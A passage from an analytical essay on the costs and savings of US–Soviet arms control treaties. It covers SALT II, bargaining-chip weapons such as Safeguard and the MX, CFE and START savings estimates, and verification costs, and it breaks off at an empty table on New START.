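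Trachtenberg and colleagues also reprint a 1969 comparison by Richard Foster of the Stanford Research Institute, who put Soviet strategic spending at $16 billion to $18 billion a year and American spending at $8 billion to $9 billion. Foster's American figure is close to the official one for 1963, but the Defense Department's plan for 1969 was $5.7 billion. He may have used a broader definition, or actual spending may have exceeded the plan. His figures predate the agreements, and a Soviet spending lead that large would make it hard to blame SALT for the buildup that followed.

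### SALT II and the price of an unbounded threat

SALT II, signed in 1979, limited each side to 2,250 missile launchers and bombers, with lower limits within that total for those carrying several warheads. It also capped the warheads on each existing type of missile at the highest number a state had tested. The United States never ratified the treaty, but both governments said they would not undercut it. Supporters of the treaty claimed that it saved money by making the future threat predictable.

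The MX missile shows why predictability could be worth paying for. The Air Force planned to hide each missile among many shelters, so that an attacker would have to strike all of them to be sure of destroying it. To use invented numbers, suppose 100 missiles move among 2,000 shelters and the Soviet Union can spare 1,000 warheads, each able to destroy one shelter. On average, half of the missiles survive. If the Soviet Union adds another 1,000 warheads, none survive, and the United States needs 4,000 shelters to protect half of them again. Because the number of shelters needed rises with the number of Soviet warheads, a treaty that limits those warheads also limits spending on shelters.

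The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 1981 that the investment cost of the MX system could reach $60 billion "or even much more" if the United States expanded it to counter a Soviet buildup. Sixty billion dollars was almost four times the entire strategic budget for that year. One alternative was to build fewer shelters and protect them with missile defences, but this would have required abandoning the ABM Treaty. The treaty therefore ruled out a possible way of protecting the missiles, although another SALT agreement limited the warheads aimed at them. It is unclear whether the defended version would have been cheaper, because it also carried technical risks.

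Five years later the office directly estimated the cost of abandoning SALT. Dombey (1986), in *Forgoing SALT*, first projected forces that stayed within the launcher limits. American warheads ready for use would still grow from about 10,500 to a peak of about 13,700 in 1996, and the Soviet Union would have some 1,600 more. American modernisation plans would go ahead almost unchanged, although the armed forces might have to retire some older weapons early. SALT II therefore saved almost nothing on the programmes the United States already wanted.

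The second projection used a CIA estimate that, without limits, a vigorous Soviet expansion could produce 21,000 warheads by the mid-1990s. That would be about 6,800 to 7,400 more than the United States planned to have. Dombey worked out three ways of matching it:

- 867 more MX missiles in existing silos
- 36 more Trident submarines with the new Trident II missile
- 270 more bombers, each carrying 28 weapons

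Any of these could add tens of billions of dollars to American costs, in 1987 prices. If matching the Soviet expansion cost $50 billion over ten years, it would add $5 billion a year, or about 2.5 per cent, to a defence budget of around $200 billion. If the expansion had a one in five chance of happening, the expected saving from SALT II would be $1 billion a year, or 0.5 per cent of the budget.

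The United States would not have had to match the Soviet buildup, however. Dombey separately estimated that close to half of a planned force of 500 small mobile missiles would survive an attack under SALT-type limits, but fewer than 15 per cent would by 1996 after a Soviet buildup. The cheapest remedy was to spread the missiles over a wider area. Submarines at sea would be no more vulnerable than before. A government that mainly wanted to be able to retaliate could therefore have responded for much less than it would have cost to match Soviet warhead numbers.

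SALT did impose some restraint. As new missiles entered service, the Soviet Union retired old ones to remain within 2,504 launchers and bombers, roughly its total when the negotiations ended. The limits also began to constrain the United States. The Federation of American Scientists, which supported SALT, pointed out that a seventh Trident submarine, due in September 1985, would take the country over the ceiling of 1,200 multiple-warhead missiles unless it retired something else. Yet each country had added about 2,000 warheads since 1982 while observing the ceilings. The limits had much more effect on which old weapons the two sides kept than on what they bought.

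Reagan announced in June 1986 that the United States would no longer be bound by SALT II, accusing the Soviet Union of violating it. His administration argued that the weak Soviet economy and the rough balance between the two forces made a large Soviet expansion unlikely. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding resolution asking him to keep to the limits. The Soviet Union never came close to 21,000 strategic warheads before it dissolved five years later. That supports the administration's view and suggests that SALT II saved little. But the two governments were also signing new treaties by 1987, so those years don't clearly show what Moscow would have built without limits.

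## Does building weapons to trade them away cost more than it saves?

Supporters of Safeguard, and of several later American weapons, also argued that the Soviet Union would make concessions to stop a weapon only once the United States had started building it. A bargaining chip is a weapon programme that a government starts or continues in order to give it up in negotiations. The half-built battleships that Hughes offered to scrap in 1921 were not chips, because Congress had ordered them for the fleet. A chip adds to military spending until a deal is reached, and its supporters hope the deal will then save more than the chip cost. The tactic became so familiar during the SALT talks that Bresler and Gray (1977) devoted an article to it, *The bargaining chip and SALT*.

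Bargaining chips are hard to use because a rival will make concessions only to avoid a weapon it expects to face, so the government has to fund the weapon, test it and act as though it means to deploy it. Officers plan around the weapon and companies hire people to make it. By the time it is convincing enough to trade, many people want to keep it. Woolf (2020), a nuclear specialist at the Congressional Research Service, points out in the sceptical review *Bargaining With Nuclear Modernization* that a system cannot both prove American commitment and be something Americans are ready to give up.

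The people who want to keep a weapon are often well placed to do so. In *Politics over Promise*, Miller (1984) observes that the Pentagon's job is to provide weapons, that few of its offices gain anything from arms control, and that a president usually needs the support of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, to get a treaty through the Senate. President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger did not pursue a ban on multiple warheads in SALT I, partly because the defence secretary and the Joint Chiefs strongly opposed one. Kissinger blamed the Soviet Union for the lack of a ban, but Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, concluded that his own side had never been seriously willing to negotiate one.

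### The expected cost of a chip

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system costs $10 billion and that the government spends 40 per cent of this before negotiations end. The talks have a 50 per cent chance of producing a deal that cancels the system. With a deal, the government has spent $4 billion. Without one, it finishes the system and spends $10 billion. The expected spending is the average of the two, $7 billion. In general:

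expected spending = cost × (1 − chance of a deal × share still unspent)

The bargaining chip has an expected cost of $7 billion if the government would not otherwise have built the system. If the government would have built it anyway, the chance of a deal saves an expected $3 billion. The chip breaks even if there was a 70 per cent chance that the government would have built the system without talks.

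These figures get worse the longer the talks take. The table, in billions of dollars, keeps the chance of a deal at 50 per cent and changes only the share that the government spends first.

| Share spent before the deal | Expected spending | Loss if the government would not otherwise have built it | Saving if it would have built it anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| 40% | 7.0 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
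| 70% | 8.5 | 8.5 | 1.5 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0 |

Spending more before a deal may also make one more likely, because the rival takes the weapon more seriously. But if a government spends 40 per cent of a $10 billion programme's cost before a deal instead of 10 per cent, the chance of a deal must rise from 50 to 75 per cent to keep its expected spending at $5.5 billion.

A government could limit its losses by cancelling the system if the talks fail. In the first example, it would then spend $4 billion whether the talks succeeded or failed. But a rival who expected this could refuse a deal and wait for the cancellation.

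So far the example leaves out what a deal would save on other programmes. If the rival gives up a weapon in return, the government may not need a defence against it. Suppose this would save $5 billion. With a 50 per cent chance of a deal, the expected saving is $2.5 billion, so a bargaining chip that the government had no other reason to build would have an expected cost of $4.5 billion instead of $7 billion. The government would break even only if the deal saved $14 billion on other programmes, which is more than the full price of the system.

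### Safeguard

In 1970, a year after the tied vote in the Senate, the Nixon administration was still asking for money for Safeguard and defended it as a bargaining chip for the SALT talks. According to Woolf, some members of Congress replied that research funding would give the negotiators enough to bargain with. Others argued that without a commitment to deploy the system, the United States would have nothing to trade, and they won. *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of Paul Nitze, who represented the Defense Department at SALT, describes leverage as Safeguard's primary purpose from the start.

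If the United States would have completed Safeguard without the talks, trading most of it away in 1972 saved the remaining $4.3 billion. If Congress would have refused to fund it without the bargaining argument, building it cost up to $6 billion. The expected saving equals the expected cost if the chance of completion without the talks was about 58 per cent. The 1969 vote suggests that the chance was at most 50 per cent, and at 50 per cent the expected net loss was a little under $1 billion. That figure overstates the loss, because Congress would have spent something on missile defence before cancelling it.

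If Safeguard brought about the ABM Treaty, the larger saving would be the cost of the missile-defence race that the treaty prevented. Cooper (2025), a former Pentagon official who worked on arms control, argues in *The Lost Art of the Bargaining Chip?* that Safeguard helped. Cooper notes that the Soviet Union rejected limits on missile defence in 1967 and signed them less than five years later. In between, the United States had started to deploy both Safeguard and missiles with several warheads.

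This evidence does not separate the effects of the two weapons. The extra warheads, which the United States wanted anyway to overwhelm Soviet defences, could have persuaded Moscow without Safeguard. Woolf adds that Soviet leaders probably knew how close the Senate vote had been, and may have had doubts about the cost and feasibility of missile defence. By 1970 they already seemed less keen on extending the system around Moscow.

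Nitze also foresaw that a bargaining chip loses its value when the legislature stops paying for it. He wanted to trade limits on Safeguard for cuts in the largest Soviet missiles, and to negotiate limits and reductions together. If the two sides agreed on limits first and Congress then cut Safeguard, he reasoned, the Soviet Union would have no reason to reduce anything in a second round. Nixon and Kissinger settled for limits in 1972, and four years later Congress had the interceptors removed from the only Safeguard site.

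### The cruise missile

In June 1972, within a month of the SALT I signing, the Pentagon asked for money to develop a long-range submarine-launched cruise missile, a small pilotless jet that flies low to avoid radar. In *The Cruise Missile and Arms Control* (1980), the economist Ron Huisken found that neither of the two officials who started the programme had a convincing military reason for it. Laird, the defence secretary, wanted to show Moscow that the United States would match its buildup. John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, worried that Soviet air defences might become able to stop ballistic warheads.

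Huisken also found clear evidence of a bargaining motive. Early in SALT I the Soviet Union had refused to discuss cruise missiles, and American officials concluded that it would keep refusing unless the United States had its own. This worked, in that by early 1975 the Soviet Union was deeply concerned about the American missile. But the Pentagon and America's NATO allies had begun to see many uses for the missile, and their growing enthusiasm left the negotiators less room to limit it. In 1976 the Pentagon decided to use the submarine version in Europe, and the next year it started a ground-launched version. After Carter cancelled the B-1 bomber, his administration presented a large force of air-launched cruise missiles as an answer to Soviet missiles.

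The United States did not trade the sea-launched missile away. A participant in the arms talks wrote in The Christian Science Monitor in December 1982 (*The bargaining chip theory*) that the country planned to buy more than 8,500 long-range cruise missiles. Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *Cruise Missiles* (2010), agrees that the programme began as a negotiating manoeuvre and then proved militarily useful, mostly with conventional warheads. He also quotes a 1978 New York Times analysis that described the programme as becoming the most expensive weapon development in the Defense Department's history.

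Bargaining may not account for the missile's whole cost. Krepon quotes William Clements, a senior Pentagon official, who remembered persuading Kissinger to approve the missile because guidance, engines and electronics had improved so much in ten years. If Clements was right, the United States would probably have developed the missile eventually, and the wish for a bargaining chip only made it spend the money sooner.

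The missile also changed what the Soviet Union bought. In February 1979 American officials revealed that the Soviets had tested an air-launched cruise missile over about 750 miles. Huisken thought Moscow had committed to new cruise missiles in 1975 or 1976, after the American programme had begun. In the early 1970s the United States had saved money by cutting its air defences, because it faced few Soviet bombers. By 1978 a new Soviet bomber was creating pressure to rebuild them, and cruise missiles would make that bomber more dangerous. Huisken found no sign that American officials had considered this cost when they started the programme. The American analysts Robert Pfaltzgraff and Jacquelyn Davis, whom Krepon also quotes, estimated in 1977 that the Soviet Union would have to spend $10 billion to $15 billion on modernising its own air defences. They expected the money to come out of Soviet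 offensive weapons, which would reallocate Soviet military spending rather than raise it.

### The missiles in Europe

The ground-launched cruise missile did end up in a trade. In December 1979 NATO decided to deploy almost 600 American missiles in Europe, a mix of ground-launched cruise missiles and Pershing II ballistic missiles. They were a response to the SS-20, a mobile Soviet missile with three warheads that could hit Western Europe but not the United States. NATO delayed the deployment until 1983 to leave time for negotiations. The talks failed, the missiles arrived, and the Soviet negotiators walked out. They returned in 1985, and the INF Treaty of December 1987 banned all such missiles. The United States destroyed 846 and the Soviet Union about 1,750.

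The timing of the trade affects the budget more than the number of missiles does. In November 1981 President Reagan offered to cancel the American deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped its own missiles. A deal then would have saved much of the cost of buying the American missiles. Moscow accepted similar terms six years later, after the United States had built and deployed them. The United States could then save only the cost of crews, guards and maintenance, minus the cost of inspections.

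At any plausible price, the missiles took up well under 1 per cent of American defence spending. Neither Woolf nor Cooper gives their price, but if each cost $10 million, 600 would have cost $6 billion, or $1.2 billion a year over five years. Woolf puts total defence spending at $317 billion in 1981 and $426 billion in 1986, evidently in later prices.

NATO announced the missiles and the offer to negotiate in the same decision, so everyone knew that the number of missiles was negotiable. But officials did not at first plan to give them all up. NATO declared that it needed new missiles even if the Soviet Union limited the SS-20, because its other nuclear weapons in Europe had short ranges and some allies doubted that the United States would risk its own cities to defend them. The Carter administration wanted equal limits on both sides. Some former officials whom Cooper interviewed still believe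 that Richard Perle, the Pentagon official behind the proposal for a total ban, expected the Soviet Union to refuse it. The idea that the United States meant to trade the missiles for a ban comes mostly from hindsight.

If NATO would have bought the missiles without any talks, it would have spent the purchase price anyway, and the treaty saved the running costs. If the wish for a deal was decisive, the treaty came too late to recover the purchase price. The allied worries that Woolf describes make the first account more likely.

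### The MX and the Strategic Defense Initiative

By 1982 the MX, a large land-based missile that the Air Force had once planned to hide among shelters, was in trouble in Congress because it was expensive and hard to protect. Its supporters then called it a bargaining chip. After one vote, a member of the House of Representatives called this rationale "the only decent argument the administration has". The following year a presidential panel, the Scowcroft Commission, recommended putting the missiles in ordinary silos, although Soviet warheads could destroy them there. It argued in part that the MX might win cuts in the heaviest Soviet missiles. Reagan made a similar case in the Washington Post under the headline "The MX: A Key to Arms Reduction".

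Woolf thinks the MX never really served as a bargaining chip. She found no evidence that the Reagan administration planned to cancel it, and she writes that the limits in START I did not restrain it. The United States agreed to eliminate the missile only in START II, a treaty signed with Russia in January 1993, ten years after the debate in Congress. By then the Pentagon had lost interest in the MX, because it had no acceptable way to make it mobile and worried less about a surprise attack. START II never entered into force.

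Cooper gives START I more credit. He writes that the treaty led the United States to curtail production of the MX, drop a plan to move the missiles around on trains, and cancel a smaller mobile missile, Midgetman, before deploying it. American negotiators had been seeking limits on the same kinds of Soviet missile while all three programmes were under way. But the cancellations came as the Soviet Union was collapsing and many Americans hoped for a peace dividend, so Congress would have had good reasons to cancel a mobile missile even without a treaty.

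The price of the silo-based MX is a better measure of the bargaining chip's cost than the $60 billion the Congressional Budget Office had mentioned, which was for an expanded shelter system that the United States never built. The United States paid for the silo version and kept the missile through START I, so any saving was limited to the later missiles and the rail system.

The Christian Science Monitor's contributor believed a cheaper deal had been available. He wrote that the two sides could have agreed in SALT II to ban all new land-based missiles with several warheads, but that the Carter administration had declined. A ban in 1979 would have come before most of the spending on the MX. He concluded that the best way to push negotiators towards such a ban was to refuse to fund production. Supporters of the missile could answer that this would have given the Soviet Union less reason to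 agree. But if the administration turned down a ban in order to keep the MX, it was not using the missile as a bargaining chip.

The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the missile-defence programme that Reagan launched in 1983, accounts for part of the $51 billion that Brookings counts from that year onwards. The United States did not trade it away. The Soviet Union wanted to keep or tighten the limits on missile defence, but the United States wanted the talks to cut offensive missiles and leave defences alone. Cooper counts SDI as leverage because Soviet leaders feared that it might one day cancel out their advantage in missiles, but this later judgement about its effect does not show that the administration was prepared to trade it. In the formula, the chance of a deal on the system itself was close to zero, so the United States could expect to pay the full cost.

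### Did the chips produce the treaties?

Trading away Safeguard or the missiles in Europe could save part of what those weapons would have cost. The other programmes could have saved money mainly by bringing about a treaty that cut spending elsewhere. Woolf argues that people who believe in bargaining chips start with a successful treaty and look back for the spending that preceded it. That method leaves out the chips that gained nothing. The Christian Science Monitor's contributor wrote that supporters had at some point called virtually every strategic programme of the SALT decade a chip, and that the United States had deployed all of them in quantity except missile defence.

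Miller lists eight American strategic weapons deployed or developed in the 1970s, including the Minuteman III, the Trident submarine, the B-1 and the air-launched cruise missile. The United States traded none of them away in that decade. Adding Safeguard, which it did trade, gives rough odds of one in nine. If all nine were bargaining chips and one in nine were the true chance of a deal, expected spending on the $10 billion system would be about $9.3 billion instead of $7 billion.

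Cooper replies that the timing of Soviet concessions matches the pressure too closely to be a coincidence. In 1967, when the United States was ahead in nuclear weapons, it proposed a freeze and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1980s the Soviet Union was ahead in numbers and favoured a freeze, and the Reagan administration opposed one. Each side wanted to stop the race when it was ahead and to catch up first when it was behind. If Cooper is right, a state that is behind has to spend before it can get an equal treaty, so that spending is part of the agreement's cost.

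Woolf and Cooper disagree most directly about 1985. Woolf attributes the INF Treaty largely to Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader that March and wanted to reduce the burden of the arms race. She points out that the Soviets first responded to the American missiles by leaving the talks. Cooper answers that Moscow agreed in January to return, before Gorbachev took over. Officials he interviewed were sure the deployment had caused this, and one called it "absolutely essential". Both accounts can be right, because the deployment may explain why the Soviet Union came back, while its offers to give up all its missiles came under Gorbachev, between October 1986 and June 1987.

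The evidence on START I favours Woolf. American defence spending rose by 34 per cent between 1981 and 1986, and the talks made no progress while it was rising. The treaty took nine years to negotiate, and the last of them went more slowly because the two sides had to agree how to count all the new American weapons. Cooper reports that the chief Soviet negotiator privately told his American counterpart that Moscow was worried about the cost of keeping up, but Cooper adds that some historians now doubt that the arms race broke the Soviet economy.

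A government may also want its rival to spend more. In 2020 Marshall Billingslea, President Trump's envoy for arms control, said that the United States knew how to "spend the adversary into oblivion". If that strategy worked, it would raise military spending on both sides for as long as the contest lasted.

Cooper defends bargaining chips as a way to get treaties that leave the two sides balanced. He does not claim that they save money, but he wants the United States to choose cheap ones. One of his proposals for dealing with Russia and China is to put 25 to 50 more warheads on existing missiles. This would need no new missile, so little money would be wasted if negotiations failed. But a rival can also match a cheap chip at little cost.

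### Money promised to win ratification

A government may also have to promise new weapons to win support for a treaty at home. Miller reports that Laird and the Joint Chiefs made a broad programme of new strategic weapons a fairly explicit condition of backing SALT I, and that Laird insisted on including the Trident submarine. In November 2010, a month before the Senate approved New START, the White House published a fact sheet on its "enduring commitment" to the nuclear deterrent. Kreps and colleagues count New START among the treaties for which a dovish president had to pay a ratification premium. Such promises raise the offset rate only if they add spending that Congress would not have approved anyway. Suppose a treaty saves $2 billion a year and the president promises $5 billion a year for other weapons. If the armed services would have received $4 billion of that without the treaty,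 the offset rate is 0.5 and the treaty still saves $1 billion a year. If they would have received only $2 billion, the offset rate is 1.5 and total spending rises by $1 billion a year.

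## How much did the treaties from 1987 to 2010 save?

SALT mostly capped forces at the size the superpowers already had or planned. The later treaties made them remove weapons, and drafts of the CFE treaty would have removed troops too, so these treaties were more likely to lower military budgets. In 1990, while diplomats were still negotiating CFE and START, Congress's budget analysts estimated how much the two treaties would save in a typical year after the armed forces had finished adjusting, in 1990 prices.

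### The price of CFE before anyone signed it

The Congressional Budget Office's *Budgetary and Military Effects of a Treaty Limiting Conventional Forces in Europe* (January 1990) estimates that NATO's draft treaty would save the United States just under $3 billion a year. The Warsaw Pact had about 57,300 tanks between the Atlantic and the Urals, and NATO had about 22,200. NATO proposed a limit of 20,000 for each side. The American share of NATO's cuts came to 600 tanks, 122 armoured personnel carriers, 112 artillery pieces, 189 helicopters and 105 aircraft. The draft also allowed the United States and the Soviet Union 275,000 troops each on foreign soil in Europe, so 30,000 American troops would have to leave.

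To estimate the savings, the office supposed that the United States would disband two of the three brigades in a heavy Army division and one and a third wings of F-16 fighters, which with their support troops made up the 30,000. Disbanding them would save slightly more than $2 billion a year in pay, maintenance and spare parts. The office also assumed that smaller forces would buy proportionately fewer new weapons, which added almost half a billion. That saving is less certain, because a unit with new tanks may not need replacements for many years. The total was about 3 per cent of spending on the Army and the tactical Air Force, the forces that the treaty covered, and less than 1 per cent of the defence budget.

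Congress had already ordered 14,600 troops out of Europe because the INF Treaty had eliminated their missiles. If those troops counted towards CFE's cut of 30,000, CFE would remove only 15,400 more and save about $550 million a year less.

The office also estimated the savings from two larger cuts that lower tension might allow. Cutting about 143,000 people would save $12 billion a year, and cutting about 322,000 would save $27 billion. Both come to roughly $84,000 a person, compared with nearly $100,000 for the treaty's cut of 30,000. Almost all the savings would come from cutting people and units, and very little from cutting tanks, the treaty's main subject.

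The larger cuts would have given up some of the security the treaty provided. By the office's measure, which combined the number and quality of weapons, Pact ground forces in central Europe were generally about 1.6 times as strong as NATO's. The treaty would have made the two sides about equal while reducing NATO's strength by at most 8 per cent. If the United States and its allies had then halved their forces to save $27 billion a year, the Pact would have regained much of its advantage.

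### START and the decision to keep modernising

By late February 1990 President Bush had proposed a lower troop ceiling that would bring about 80,000 Americans home. Reischauer (1990), the director of the Congressional Budget Office, told a House subcommittee that the smallest cuts needed to comply with both CFE and START would save the United States $9 billion a year, about 3 per cent of the defence budget. The armed forces would disband two heavy divisions and two fighter wings, retire older nuclear weapons, and reduce active-duty personnel by about 107,000.

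This estimate depended on two assumptions. One was that troops who left Europe would also leave the armed forces, although Reischauer acknowledged that the treaty might not require all of them to do so. An army that moves a division from Germany to Kansas still has to pay it. Reischauer said the key decision for the budget was the number of units and troops, not their location.

The other assumption was that the United States would keep buying every new nuclear weapon it had planned. START would limit warheads, missiles and bombers but would mostly let each side choose which ones to keep. The Congressional Budget Office's *Budgetary and Military Effects of the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START) Treaty* (1990) compares three ways to comply.

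| Response to START | Newer weapons in the force | Saving a year, against 1990 spending |
|---|---|---|
| Buy everything planned | 50 MX missiles on trains, 500 small mobile missiles, 23 Trident submarines, 132 B-2 bombers | $3 billion |
| Buy less | 50 MX missiles on trains, 250 small mobile missiles, 20 Trident submarines, 66 B-2 bombers | $8 billion |
| Buy nothing beyond existing contracts | 17 Trident submarines, 15 B-2 bombers | $12 billion |

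All three forces complied with the treaty and had between 8,600 and 8,900 warheads ready for use. The $9 billion gap between the cheapest and most expensive forces therefore came from choices that START left open. Buying everything would save less than $400 million a year on purchases, and costs could rise at first, while the new weapons were arriving and the old ones were still in place.

The United States ended up close to the cheapest force, with 18 Trident submarines, 21 B-2 bombers and neither mobile missile. START would have allowed it to buy far more, so the treaty accounts for little of the difference in cost.

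Reischauer also described steeper cuts that would save $26 billion to $80 billion a year. The largest option would have ended purchases of all the main strategic weapons, disbanded eight active Army divisions, retired 108 ships and cut research by $10 billion a year. That option fit the view that CFE and START would be carried out, but it also assumed that the changes in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe could not reverse without substantial warning.

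### What the signed treaties required

The negotiators dropped the troop limits before NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the CFE treaty in November 1990. The budget office's revised estimate put the direct saving at zero. The United States had to destroy 1,898 tanks, 375 armoured vehicles and 109 artillery pieces in Europe or give them to an ally. It could take them all from the reserves it stored there to replace wartime losses, so it did not have to disband any units and would save only a little storage space. The estimate is in a set of treaty documents that also includes Woolsey's *CFE Treaty Called "Some Reasonable and Decent Fences"*, a speech by the chief American negotiator.

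Cutting American troops in Europe to 225,000, as Bush had suggested, would still save about $6 billion a year, and cutting them to 100,000 would save $14 billion. But Washington alone would now decide on these cuts, and the office noted that the Pentagon's budget plan of February 1991 might already include some of them.

The Soviet cuts also shrank before the signing. In NATO's draft the Pact would have lost about 37,300 tanks, but the figures it declared when it signed committed it to destroying 13,191. Unilateral withdrawals explain part of the difference. The Soviet Union had also moved large numbers of weapons east of the Urals, where the treaty did not apply. Moving them did not recover the money spent on buying them. Moscow also claimed that three of its army divisions now belonged to the navy and were exempt. The other 21 signatories rejected that claim, and in June 1991 Moscow accepted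 equivalent cuts.

START's claimed saving depended on the baseline. The office measured its $3 billion to $12 billion saving against 1990 spending, and even the $3 billion included Poseidon submarines and some B-52 bombers that the armed forces were going to retire anyway. Compared with the forces' existing plans, the treaty would have saved less.

In testimony on START, the Congressional Budget Office thought that the United States could save over $5 billion a year, compared with the administration's plans, by not deploying a missile defence. START did not limit such defences, but the Soviet Union had reserved the right to exceed START's warhead limits if the United States abandoned the ABM Treaty to build them. The office found it difficult to say how much of the saving would be due to START.

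Deeper nuclear cuts would have saved little. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that, had START II taken effect, cutting to its limit of 3,000 to 3,500 warheads would have saved about $800 million a year in the long run, in 1998 prices. A limit of 2,500 might have saved $1.5 billion a year, or nothing beyond START II's savings if the armed forces kept nearly all their submarines, missiles and bombers and put fewer warheads on each. Even a limit of 1,000, a sixth of what START I allowed, would have saved only about $2 billion a year.

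### Paying for inspections

START and CFE let each side inspect the other's bases, and many people in Washington feared that inspections would cost more than the treaties saved. The Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Costs of Verification and Compliance Under Pending Arms Treaties* (1990) covers CFE, START, two treaties limiting the size of underground nuclear explosions and a US–Soviet agreement on chemical weapons. It estimates a one-time cost of $0.6 billion to $3.0 billion and a yearly cost of $0.2 billion to $0.7 billion.

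| Agreement | One-time cost ($ million) | Yearly cost ($ million) | Yearly saving expected in 1990 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| START | 410 to 1,830 | 100 to 390 | about 3,000 |
| CFE | 105 to 780 | 25 to 100 | about 6,000 |
| Nuclear testing treaties | 85 to 200 | 50 to 100 | 0 |
| Chemical weapons agreement | 45 to 220 | 15 to 70 | about 200 |

The money would pay for inspections, escorts for foreign inspectors, the destruction of equipment and continuous monitoring of some factories. Not all of it would be new spending, since the armed forces could use aircraft and staff they already had. The office left out the cost of dismantling old submarines, which the navy would have paid anyway, but included the cost of cutting out their missile tubes, which only the treaty required.

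With savings of $9.2 billion a year, verification mattered little, because only an offset rate of about 0.93 to 0.98 would have wiped out the gain. It mattered more after the signing. CFE had no gross saving, so its inspections were a net cost. START's saving may have been small too. If, say, existing plans would have saved nine-tenths of the $3 billion anyway, inspections at $100 million to $390 million a year would have taken between a third of the remaining saving and more than all of it. The United States also began to pay for dismantling weapons in the former Soviet republics, with up to $400 million of defence money in the first year.

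Inspections turned out cheaper than the analysts had expected. In January 1990 they had warned that CFE might cost many times as much to verify as the INF Treaty, on which the United States was spending about $150 million a year. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, later estimated that carrying out CFE would cost somewhat more than $134 million over the first three years, or about $45 million a year (GAO 1993). That was less than a third of the INF figure. The budget office's revised range for CFE had implied a cost of at least $205 million over the first three years. GAO's total excludes the Central Intelligence Agency, which did not provide its costs.

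American officials could have spent even less. They joined most of the inspections that other NATO members led, which cost about $2 million, and often flew inspectors on military instead of commercial aircraft, which added $3 million in the first year. They also paid a contractor an extra $1 million to destroy 600 old tanks in Italy early, although the United States had already met its limits by giving about 2,800 weapons to Greece, Norway, Portugal, Spain and Turkey. Those countries then had to destroy older equipment of their own. The alliance got better tanks, but the transfers saved the United States only the cost of scrapping the weapons.

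Satellites could have cost far more than inspections. The budget office guessed from unclassified sources that one optical reconnaissance satellite cost $1.25 billion to $1.75 billion. The midpoint of that range equals the cost of four to fifteen years of START inspections. The office doubted that the United States would buy many more satellites to check the treaties, because the country already collected most of the information for other reasons and inspections might replace some of that collection.

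### Why budgets fell in the 1990s

American spending on national defence fell from about $299 billion in fiscal year 1990 to about $268 billion in 1998. Prices rose by roughly 18 per cent over that time, so annual spending fell by around $70 billion in 1990 prices, or nearly a quarter. Active-duty personnel dropped from about 2.1 million to 1.4 million, a deeper cut than in Reischauer's $80 billion option.

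How much of the $70 billion belongs to the treaties depends on what would have happened without them.

| What the treaties get credit for | Saving a year | Share of the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the cuts would have come anyway | 0 | 0% |
| START's retirement of older weapons, measured against 1990 spending | $3 billion | About 4% |
| Disbanding 80,000 troops as well | $9 billion | About 13% |

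The third row counts troop cuts under CFE that the signed treaty did not contain. In April 1990, while those cuts were still in the draft, GAO had already judged that the treaty itself would produce only a limited peace dividend (*NATO-Warsaw Pact*, 1990). It expected American savings to come from the Pentagon's decision to shrink its forces instead of moving them.

The treaties may also have saved money indirectly. The budget office raised the possibility that they would save little or nothing, because the threat had already receded enough to allow much larger cuts. It answered that the Soviet Union probably would not have destroyed its largest missiles or thousands of tanks without treaties, and that the United States might not have cut deeply without being sure of those reductions. If so, the treaties also account for part of the remaining $61 billion or more.

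The office's revised measure of the ground balance in central Europe gives a rough idea of how large that part could be. In 1988 the Pact was about 1.5 times as strong as NATO. Unilateral Soviet and East European cuts lowered the ratio to 1.2, and the break-up of the Pact, which left NATO facing only Soviet forces, lowered it to about 1. CFE would lower it to 0.6. By this measure, the treaty accounted for 0.4 of the total drop of 0.9, or a little under half.

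That is the best case for CFE, but events soon weakened it. The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, before the treaty took effect, and eight successor states divided its obligations. Even without a treaty, Russia could not have used the tanks of Ukraine and Belarus as its own. The balance of forces is also a poor guide to the budget. If American spending had closely followed it, the large improvement in the balance between 1988 and 1990 would have brought a large cut immediately.

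The timing of American decisions also suggests that the treaties were not the main cause of the cuts. Real defence budgets had been shrinking since the mid-1980s. In August 1990, three months before the CFE signing, Bush announced a plan to cut the armed forces by about a quarter over five years. Congress then passed the Budget Enforcement Act of 1990, which limited defence spending through fiscal year 1993. Under these limits, any extra verification costs arguably had to come out of other defence spending, and treaty savings could lower the total only if Congress chose to spend less than the limit. The federal deficit was another reason to cut. The Congressional Budget Office expected it to reach $362 billion in 1992, more than the entire defence budget.

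This sequence fits Koubi's finding that agreements tend to come once a buildup is already slowing. But the return to buildups that she describes after three years did not happen here. American spending stayed low for most of the decade, most likely because the Soviet Union had collapsed.

The CFE drafts required troop cuts only from the United States and the Soviet Union, but NATO's European members still cut their real military spending by between a tenth and a fifth over the decade. Britain announced large reductions in July 1990, before the treaty was signed. The Europeans faced the same weaker threat, so this does not rule out an indirect effect of CFE, but it does show that governments did not need a treaty obligation to disband troops.

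Russia's spending fell much further, and its economy explains much of the fall. Treat Soviet output as 100 and military spending as 15, the share that EPRS gives for the 1980s. Russia produced about 60 of that 100, and its output then shrank by around 40 per cent during the 1990s, to 36. By the late 1990s it spent roughly 3.5 per cent of that on its armed forces, or about 1.3. Military spending had fallen by more than 90 per cent:

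- The break-up of the Soviet Union removed 6 points, though other republics took over part of the burden.
- The economic slump removed 3.6 points.
- The lower share of output removed the remaining 4.1 points.

These are round figures, and estimates of Soviet military spending vary widely. A treaty could have cut spending only by lowering the military share, and Russia was also lowering that share because the state could not collect enough tax to pay its soldiers on time. GAO found in 1993 that inflation and other economic problems were making it hard for former Warsaw Pact countries even to budget for carrying out the CFE treaty.

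### What a limit prevents

New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Both countries had already made most of their cuts by then, so its saving would have to be money that the United States did not spend on a larger force. The Congressional Budget Office's *The Potential Costs of Expanding U.S. Strategic Nuclear Forces* (2020) gives an idea of that amount by estimating the cost, in 2020 dollars, of returning to the limits of three earlier treaties.

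| Deployed warheads | How the United States gets there | One-time cost ($ billion) | Extra yearly cost ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
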